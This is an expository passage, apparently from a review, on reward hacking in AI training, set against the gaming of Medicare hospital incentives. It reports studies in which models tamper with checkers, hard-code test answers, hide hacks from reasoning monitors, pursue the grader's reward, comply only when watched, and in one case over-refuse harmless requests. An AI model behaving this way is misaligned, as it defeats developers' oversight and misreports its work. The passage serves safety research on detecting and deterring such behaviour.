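Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the reward models in an ensemble need to be. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in random seed, and turned each into five reward models. They then used the reward models to pick the best of many summaries and measured how often the chosen summary beat an ordinary one.

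| Who picked the summary | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five that shared the same initial training | 87.3% |
| Five with separate initial training | 90% |

Ensembles helped, and more varied ensembles helped more. But when the researchers trained models against the ensembles, several hacks persisted. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Every member of the ensemble had learned to give higher scores to these features, so averaging the scores did not remove the bias.

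This also makes ensembles designed to save computing less promising. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including reward models that share most of their network and differ only in a small final part. Mistakes common to all the models are likely to arise in the shared part.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much an ensemble is worth. If *J* graders make errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between two graders' errors is ρ, then

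effective number of graders = J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Four graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent graders, and adding more graders with the same correlation would never bring the total above 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real graders counted as about 1.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

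Optimization makes the remaining errors worse, because a developer who picks the highest-scoring of *K* answers is likely to pick one that the graders overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that the average overrating can be as large as √(2 × error variance × ln K), leaving aside any error common to all answers to the prompt. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises this upper limit by 73%. Replacing one grader with four that are together worth 1.5 independent graders lowers it by 18%.

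In a test on school maths problems, five judges chose only slightly better than one. Choosing by the average of five judges' scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did, although a correct answer was available for about 37%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

Agreement among the judges does not show that the score is safe. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, their scores look exactly like those for an answer that really is two points better, so no statistic calculated from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

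In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), a model learned school maths from a reward based on the probability a grader gave that its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write things like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging across four different graders made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the grader the true answer on 1% of the questions largely prevented it.

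Errors that AI judges share can harm a model even when it isn't exploiting them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A strict AI judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had got right before training. Five judges from different labs doubted the same answers, and training on their majority vote was hardly better, with two models refusing 85% and 95% of these questions.

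Hospital composites drawn from one set of claims can have correlated errors, since one coder may record every measure. AI judges can have them too, although they are separate programs, because they have learned from similar data and all read the same answer. The mechanism is almost the same in both settings, but the evidence for it is better in AI, where researchers have measured the correlations. The same remedy also seems to apply, since a small amount of evidence from a different source can help more than several extra graders.

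A reward signal can sometimes work even if it comes from the model being trained. Yue and Vance also collected 32 answers per question from each model before training, then rewarded the model for giving the answer most of them agreed on. On average, the results were within 0.2 points on a 100-point scale of those from using an answer key, and the models refused only 9% to 11% of questions about former capitals they knew. The HRRP's use of diagnoses from the previous year has a similar advantage, because data that a hospital or a model supplies about itself can be fairly trustworthy if it is collected before there is an incentive to change it.

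### Length correction and risk adjustment

Some grader biases are known in advance, and a preference for long answers is the most familiar. Biases about style are particularly worth correcting because they spread to new questions. When Yue and Vance's judge wrongly accepted a particular answer, the model repeated the mistake mostly on that question, but training with a grader that rewarded length led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs.

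The correction looks much like risk adjustment:

corrected score = score − expected score for an answer of that length

Suppose a 400-word answer scores 3.0 and a 200-word answer scores 2.6. If typical answers of those lengths score 2.5 and 2.0, subtracting the typical scores leaves 0.5 and 0.6, so the shorter answer ranks higher. *CoLD* (2025) lists several ways to correct for length. The simplest deducts a fixed amount per word. Others estimate the expected score from answers of similar length, or train a separate model to estimate the effect of length so the developer can remove it.

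Correcting a reward's known biases can bring large gains. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average length of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the reward rescaled for length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. But correction is rarely complete. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best method still left a correlation of 0.468 between the reward model's score and answer length, though some of that may be legitimate because longer answers are sometimes better.

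The model fully controls the variable used for the correction, whereas a hospital only partly influences the patient data used in risk adjustment. The model can still raise its reward by padding if the correction is slightly too weak, or by leaving things out if it is slightly too strong.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* how correcting one bias can worsen another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a reward deduction for length. The strongest deduction shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The chance that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one also fell, from 72% to 65%. Training without the deduction caused none of this. A likely explanation is that the model saved words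 by cutting caveats, since the reward model tends to prefer confident answers.

A developer who checked only length, or only a multiple-choice test on which accuracy didn't change, would have called the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They also retested one published correction. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the *same* prompt, the four most advanced reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the new bias was larger than the old one. The pooled figure was misleading because training usually depends on comparing answers to the same prompt.

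Length correction resembles risk adjustment mainly in form. Both compare a score with an expected value, and both can go wrong when the party being scored influences the variable being adjusted for. A hospital can do this by recording an illness that a patient doesn't have. But a program counts the words in a model's answer exactly, so the model can change the count only by changing the answer itself, and the harm appears there.

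Comparing each answer with others to the same prompt is a closer counterpart to risk adjustment. It corrects for how hard the prompt is, much as risk adjustment corrects for how sick the patients were. The model also can't make the prompt look harder than it is. But the comparison doesn't correct for length, because answers to the same prompt can differ in length.

Developers can also try to remove many biased features at once. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the reward that a trained model seems to be optimizing, split it into features that people can inspect, and flag those that are unusually strong in examples of known hacking. They then retrain the model without the flagged features or with a penalty on them. This method can address biases other than length, but it needs examples of each hack, so, much like the penalties in the medical experiment, it can miss hacks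 that developers haven't yet identified.

### Capping the reward

If the model can exploit any remaining bias, a developer can limit how much a higher score raises the reward. The table shows how much reward a model gains by padding an answer in a hypothetical case where padding adds 0.2 to the grader's score. The capped reward equals the score up to 0.6 and stays at 0.6 for higher scores. The pass-or-fail reward is 1 for a score above 0.6 and 0 otherwise.

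| Answer before and after padding | Uncapped | Capped at 0.6 | Pass or fail at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong, 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

A cap on the reward stops the model from padding answers that are already good. Pass-or-fail scoring also removes the gain from padding answers well below the passing line, but it greatly increases the gain from padding a wrong answer near that line. Medicare's penalty for the worst quarter of hospitals creates a similar incentive near its cutoff.

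*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared uncapped and pass-or-fail rewards in a 4-billion-parameter model learning competition mathematics. The reward came from a critic, a separate network that estimates the chance that a solution is correct. Among equally correct solutions to the same problem, the critic gave longer ones lower scores. A model trained on the uncapped score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps and effectively stopped reasoning.

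The researchers then corrected the score for length. They estimated its effect separately for correct and incorrect solutions, so that the correction wouldn't hide that long solutions are more often wrong. The model still exploited the bias that remained, and its answers became shorter or longer depending on the strength of the correction. Its accuracy on one competition reached 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of a model trained on the true answers, but later declined.

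Turning the corrected score into pass or fail stopped the drift. Average length stayed within 13% of its starting value, but accuracy on the same competition peaked lower, at an average of 25.7% over three runs. The overall gains from any of this training were small. After 300 steps, one of the pass-or-fail models averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for the model trained on true answers and 40.0% for the starting model.

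This is compatible with the hospital evidence, which favoured sliding scales over cliffs, because hospitals can lose more from manipulation than models do. A sliding scale protects a hospital payer when each false entry costs the hospital more than it gains, for example because of audits. A model loses almost nothing by padding or shortening an answer, so it will exploit even a gentle slope. A sliding scale therefore won't protect against gaming in AI training unless the developer ensures that the model loses more from manipulation than it gains. Flat stretches still work in training, because neither a hospital nor a model gains by raising a score that no longer affects its payment or reward.

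The sudden jump in reward at Li and colleagues' pass mark may have done little harm because their critic scored most correct solutions near 1 and most incorrect ones near 0, so few fell close to the mark. A less decisive critic would leave more wrong answers close enough to cross it. Li and colleagues didn't test a reward that rises gradually and then levels off, which would avoid the jump but still reward padding weak answers. A developer who uses a pass mark can check whether scores bunch near it, as analysts did with ambulance response times.

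## Auditing and penalising reward hacking during AI training

Correcting, capping and combining scores all leave the developer dependent on a cheap grader. Like Medicare's auditors, a developer can also check a sample of the high-scoring outputs by a better method and cut the reward for any that fail. The better method might be a programmer reading the code or an expert looking up each claim. Checking all of the millions of outputs that training can involve would be too expensive. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* described monitoring models by hand as the only general remedy for reward hacking, but as unlikely to keep up as models' work became more complex. Checking a small sample can still help a lot. In the school maths experiment described earlier, showing the grader the true answer to 1% of the questions largely prevented the model's collapse.

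### The average reward for a hack

Let G be the reward a hack gains when nobody catches it, P the penalty when somebody does, and d the chance of being caught. The average reward for the hack is:

(1 − d) × G − d × P

The hack lowers the model's expected reward once P is larger than G × (1 − d) ÷ d. The same condition deters a hospital, with its fine of f × G in place of P.

Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1 when it goes unchecked, and the developer checks a random tenth of outputs with a method that never errs. With a penalty of 9 for each hack caught, hacks earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as if the developer had checked every output and refused to reward hacks. The drawback is that the rewards are noisy. Each hack earns either 1 or −9, so the model may have to produce many hacks before training reflects their average reward of 0. If the developer checked half the outputs,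 a penalty of 1 would be enough to bring the average to 0.

Real checks make mistakes, and the expected reward for a hack has to be compared with that for an honest attempt. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of programming tasks honestly, or pass the tests every time by tampering with them. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and a flagged output earns −P. The checker examines 20% of passing outputs. Among those, it flags 95% of the hacks and 5% of the honest solutions. A hack therefore has a 19% chance of being penalised, and an honest solution has a 1% chance.

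| Penalty | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 50 | −8.69 | 0.20 |

Honest work earns more reward than hacking once the penalty passes about 2.2. Raising the penalty much further does little good and some harm, because false alarms reduce the reward for honest work. Above a penalty of 99, the model would earn more by failing on purpose than by solving the task.

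False alarms matter more when hacks are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 outputs are hacks, the checker will flag about 9 or 10 of them and about 50 honest solutions, so about five-sixths of the penalties will fall on honest work. These mistakes are unlikely to be random. If the checker tends to flag unusual code, the penalties will train the model to avoid unusual code, even when it is good.

The formula also treats d as fixed, although training changes it. Suppose that 90 of every 100 hacks are crude edits, which the checker catches 95% of the time, and 10 are subtle ones, which it catches 5% of the time. The overall detection rate starts high, at 86%. If an undetected hack gains 1 and a detected one loses 1, crude hacks earn −0.9 on average and subtle ones +0.9. Training therefore removes the crude hacks and reinforces the subtle ones, so the detection rate falls towards 5%. *Rewarded for Not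 Getting Caught* (2026) describes this selection and adds that it compounds over repeated rounds of training.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, is more pessimistic, concluding that more training can make a model less safe because the model gets better at evading the monitor. Baum thinks improving the monitor helps, but the developer must still keep ahead of the model, and even one failure might be unacceptable. Because this argument is based on incentives, it doesn't establish how fast detection would fall in practice. A developer could measure that by regularly checking a fresh random sample with the costly method, including outputs that the usual checker passed.

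### Deterrence and learning from samples

Most of Medicare's savings from audits came from admissions that hospitals stopped making. A hospital can read a new rule, work out what auditors will look for, and change its behaviour before anyone checks a claim.

Ordinary reward training has no such step, because it changes a model only through outputs that the model has already produced. A penalty for something the model never does in training has no effect, however large it is. If a model hacks once in 1,000 outputs, a batch of 256 has a 77% chance of containing no hacks, and when there is one, the checker still has to pick that output to check. Developers therefore can't rely on an audit's reputation to prevent most hacks. On the other hand, a model in ordinary training can't go bankrupt, appeal, or tidy up its records after an audit is announced.

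*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment that shows how much reward hacking depends on what a model has sampled. The task is an arithmetic puzzle, such as reaching 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each once. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the program that checks the answer, and it returns edited versions of both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the checker to accept anything. The researchers can verify the arithmetic themselves, so they can count the hacks exactly.

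This loophole is easy for a person to spot, but only two of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters learned to exploit it from reward training alone. The researchers then started again with the other six, training them to imitate 15,599 worked examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reward training. They had kept every example that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of them (roughly 190) were hacks. After this, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had not learned to exploit the loophole the first time hacked in over 96% of its final answers.

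The examples also influenced which hack the models used. The Qwen model nearly always rewrote the checker, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A smaller model that discovered hacking without examples always changed the puzzle instead.

Training on samples can also change how a model behaves on other tasks, though. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of the Qwen model's passing solutions that were cheats rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. These cheats were of a different kind, usually writing the answers to the visible tests directly into the code. One model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, still didn't cheat after imitating the contaminated examples, and the researchers could only guess why.

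*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) likewise found that training on a task mostly amplified violations that earned reward and that the model already committed. A few violations appeared on tasks where the original model had shown none. These could be new, or they could have been too rare to show up earlier. The main comparison used 48 attempts per setting, and a violation that occurs in 2% of attempts has a 38% chance of not appearing in 48 attempts.

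### Models that pursue reward

A model might behave more like a hospital if it tried to do what it thought the grader would reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, because a model can learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering who is grading it. A reward-seeker can also behave well, as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

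This makes reward-seeking hard to measure, because a reward-seeking model and an honest one do the same thing whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which the grader likes compact loops in Python code and the developer likes ordinary ones. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Then they compared the code that the copies wrote:

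grader gap = share of compact loops when the grader likes them − share when the grader dislikes them

If the shares are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points and the model sides with the grader. A model that sides with the developer has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents set the user against the developer, with no grader involved, the gap stayed small, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everybody. To check the method, the researchers tried it on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less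 in a second hacking model, but Redwood had judged that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

The results on honesty are the closest parallel to an announced audit. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the job without it. Some documents the model had read said that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others said the reverse. The late version's honesty depended on these beliefs far more than the early version's did. Nobody had rewarded or penalised either version for keeping such promises after it read the documents, so the model was responding to an expected reward, much as a hospital does.

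The experiment differs from the hospital case in important ways. The documents changed what the model thought the grader wanted, but not how often it expected to be checked, so the experiment doesn't show that a model weighs the chance of being caught against the penalty. The researchers also had to instil the beliefs through further training, because models can distrust claims in a prompt, so a developer probably couldn't get the same effect by announcing an audit.

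*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found that as capabilities training continued, a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, may help explain such trends with a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reward training. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere.

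A rough example shows why. If a developer spreads 10,000 training tasks over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can earn reward about 1,000 times, compared with about 10 times if the tasks are spread over 1,000 environments. Working out what the grader rewards could help on all 10,000 tasks in both cases. Developers have good reasons to vary their training, but if the prediction is right, doing so will make models respond more to the audits they expect and rely less on narrow tricks.

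Audits could then discourage hacks the model had never tried, as they do in hospitals, but the good behaviour might last only where the model expected someone to look. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* argues that training can't distinguish a model that always follows a rule from one that follows it only when a violation would be noticed, except that the second earns more on unwatched tasks. It concedes that a preference for simple solutions would favour the model that always complies. However, models trained on large bodies of text can already recognise tests to some extent, which makes conditional compliance easier to learn.

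Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but the low rate could come from honesty or from recognising when a grader is likely to object. Only a test like Højmark and colleagues' would help distinguish the two.

### Penalties compared with prompts

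Khalifa and colleagues used their puzzle to compare several remedies on the Qwen model that had become the worst hacker. One was a penalty, p, which they set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75:

- solving the puzzle earns 1
- passing the test by tampering earns 1 − p
- failing the test earns 0

They also tried mild and strict versions of an instruction not to modify the checker. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, takes the opposite approach. The training prompt tells the model about the loophole, so that the model learns to hack only when told about it, and the developer removes this text after training. Finally, they removed the hacked examples from o4-mini's answers before training the model to imitate those answers.

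| Remedy | Hacking | Puzzles really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mild instruction | Below 20% | Levelled off near 40% |
| Strict instruction | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing hacked examples | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

All the remedies therefore reduced hacking, and the instructions did so faster than the penalties. But a developer who tracked only the hacking rate would have picked the wrong remedy, because a model that solves no puzzles is useless even if it doesn't hack.

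The penalties' success is a little surprising, because a hack still earned more than a failed attempt. With p at 0.75, for example, tampering earned 0.25. The penalties probably worked because training scores each answer relative to others for the same puzzle, so a real solution still outscores the hacks. On puzzles the model never solves, a hack is still the highest-scoring answer, which may explain some of the remaining hacking. Larger penalties reduced hacking more.

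The penalties also reduced cheating on tasks not used in training, though they did not fully undo the effect of the contaminated examples. On HumanEval, the share of passing solutions that were cheats fell from 0.38 without a penalty to 0.15 with the largest one, which is still five times the model's original rate of 0.03. On a harder set of problems from the LeetCode website, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. These figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI monitor identified the cheats, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

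These results required less access to the true reward than rewarding only correct solutions would, since that needs an exact check of every answer throughout training. The penalty needs only a way to detect tampering. In this environment a wrong answer can't pass unless the model has edited the puzzle or the checker, so a program that compares the files before and after each attempt would catch every hack. Removing the hacked examples needs an exact check, but only once, on a fixed set of answers. Khalifa and colleagues recommend removing the examples where that check is feasible, and using the penalty otherwise.

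The main reason for caution is that the study checked every output instead of a sample, and detected in effect 100% of the hacks with no false alarms. A medical answer that sounds right but isn't would be harder to detect, because it leaves no edited file behind. The experiment shows that penalties can preserve real performance when detection is nearly perfect, but not how well they would work with the imperfect checkers that most developers have. Khalifa and colleagues also mention a simpler fix for this particular hack, which is to put the checker where the model can't write to it.

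Instructions work much better on models that have finished training. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Five models cheated in 88% of comparable attempts, while two Claude models followed the specification without being told to. With one added sentence stating whether the test or the specification had priority, no model cheated in 280 attempts, and the models reported the conflict in all but one. These models could already do the work honestly and only needed to know what the user wanted, whereas in the puzzle experiment, training kept rewarding hacks despite the instruction.

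### An auditor trained against a hacker

Where no program can detect every hack, a developer could train a detector. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, did this by making two models, a hacker and an auditor, compete. The hacker learns to write answers that a fixed reward model scores highly. The auditor, a small network, estimates the chance that an answer is genuine. The hacker loses reward when that estimate is low, so it learns less obvious tricks, and the auditor then learns from those.

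The auditor's input is the reward model's internal activity just before the final score, not the answer itself. This activity contains much more information than the score does. The auditor's genuine examples were answers that people preferred and that also passed a check suited to the task. Its examples of exploitation were hacker answers that outscored the preferred answer while differing from it in unusual ways. The researchers also kept a store of old tricks that had fooled the auditor, so that it could still detect them after the hacker switched to new ones.

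After this contest, the researchers froze the auditor and trained an ordinary model with a modified reward:

audited reward = reward × (auditor's confidence)^γ

In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the reward model scored the two groups almost equally, with averages of 0.91 and 0.89. The auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. The exponent γ sets how severe the audit is. With γ at 2, an answer with a confidence of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with 0.21 keeps 4%.

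The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "Retrained grader" means the researchers used the hacker's answers to improve the reward model once, with no auditor.

| | Before reward training | Ordinary reward | Retrained grader | With auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to a mistaken user | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
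| Games the coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Passes hidden coding tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The auditor removed most of the hacking while barely reducing useful performance, and results were similar for two other models. Retraining the grader on the same evidence helped less, presumably because the model could find new weaknesses in the repaired grader. Even with the auditor, the Llama model gamed the coding tests almost five times as often as it had before reward training.

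Under the deterrence condition, this method takes back the gain but adds no fine. That would not deter gaming in Medicare, which checked at most 4% of admissions. It works here because the auditor examines every answer and misclassified only about 4% to 9% in either direction, so a hack rarely keeps much of its reward. In another test, however, the auditor ranked a genuine answer above an exploit only 82% of the time, which is lower than expected from those error rates. Its accuracy seems to depend a good deal on which answers it judges.

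An auditor's accuracy also depends on the type of hack. Auditors trained to detect flattery were fairly good at detecting padding, and vice versa, but both were only slightly better than chance at detecting gamed code. A developer would need to train a separate auditor for each broad type of exploit, or a single auditor on all of them, which worked nearly as well.

This network has less to work with than an auditor of hospital claims, who can check a claim against the patient's notes. It has only what the reward model has already processed, so if nothing in the reward model distinguishes false medical claims from true ones, the auditor can't distinguish them either. The auditor is also frozen during the final training, and Baum's argument predicts that a model will gradually learn to evade it. Beigi and colleagues think that training the auditor against a hacker makes it robust to this. Their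 results support that for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might find tricks that the hacker missed. Occasional checks by people would reveal whether this had happened.

### When the penalty reaches written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often includes a plan to take a shortcut. A monitor that reads it can catch hacks that leave no trace in the answer. But penalising the model for what the monitor finds can train it either to stop taking shortcuts or to take them without mentioning them.

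In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally let a grader that penalised shortcuts see the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features of the answers that usually go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could avoid the penalty by leaving hacks out of its reasoning instead of stopping them, much as a hospital can avoid a penalty for self-reported infections by not recording them.

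If the features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. The decline in discussion looks larger in the 61% figure because that figure is based on words, not hacks.

The change also raises the penalty a developer needs. A monitor that caught every discussed hack and no others would have detected 89% of hacks at the start, when a penalty of 0.13 times the gain would have been enough to make hacking unprofitable. By the end it would have detected 64%, and the penalty would have had to be 0.57 times the gain.

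The evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in its reasoning is fairly good. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. The evidence that the penalty increased hacking is weaker, because hacking often increases during reward training anyway. Khalifa and colleagues recount an earlier case at OpenAI in which a model at first openly rewrote its tests and, under stronger pressure, learned to hide its intentions while still hacking at a high rate.

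Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google responds by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning to find hacks and then repair the environment that allowed them. This keeps the reasoning more useful as a record, but doesn't guarantee that it is honest. Baum argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning even when no grader looks at the reasoning, because a model that talks itself into a rewarded violation scores higher than one that talks itself out of it. Similarly, some models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* called the tests "the source of truth" to justify editing one they had been told to leave alone, so a monitor looking for a confession would find only a bad argument.

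### Revising the reward after later evidence

Some evidence arrives only after a model has been trained. Code that passed its tests may crash a month later, and a confident forecast may turn out wrong. Medicare dealt with a similar delay in its outlier payments by recalculating them from the final accounts and recovering the difference.

A developer can't recover a reward in this sense, because the training algorithm has already used it to adjust the model's internal settings. Lowering the recorded score afterwards doesn't change those settings. The developer could give the old output a negative reward and train on it again, but by then the model may have extended the trick to other tasks, as the Qwen model did when it went from rewriting checkers to hard-coding answers. Penalising the original output might not correct all of this behaviour.

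The prospect of a later revision might also deter a model that pursues reward, depending on what the model cares about. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on its current task, so it would be deterred only if it expected the revision to count towards that task. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something closer to a withheld bonus, in which the developer would give such a model the reward it wants only if nobody noticed it acting dangerously. As with hospitals, this gives the model a reason to behave well but also a reason to hide dangerous behaviour.

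Unlike Medicare, developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the mistake, correct the reward or delete the bad examples, and train again. The puzzle experiment gives some idea of the benefit, because removing about 190 hacked examples before training prevented nearly all the hacking and gave the best performance of any remedy. However, developers would have to repeat all the training done since that copy was saved, which could take a prohibitive amount of computing time late in a large run.

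An alternative that takes fewer resources is to repair the finished model. Beigi and colleagues tested this by applying IR³, their method for finding the features behind known hacks, to 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models that had already completed reward training. The most effective version, which penalised the suspect features, reduced the gap between the reward model's score and the true score from 1.86 to 0.41 in a setting where the researchers knew the true score. In a model that had become overcautious, it cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The models' general abilities stayed within 3% of their original level.

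In a simpler version, the model writes several answers to each prompt and is then trained to imitate the one that scores well without the suspect features. This achieved about 80% of the improvement with half the computation.

These large improvements suggest that reward hacking can often be reversed after a model has learned it. But IR³ needs 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hack, and its success was measured on those same kinds, so somebody has to find later evidence of hacking before IR³ can act on it.
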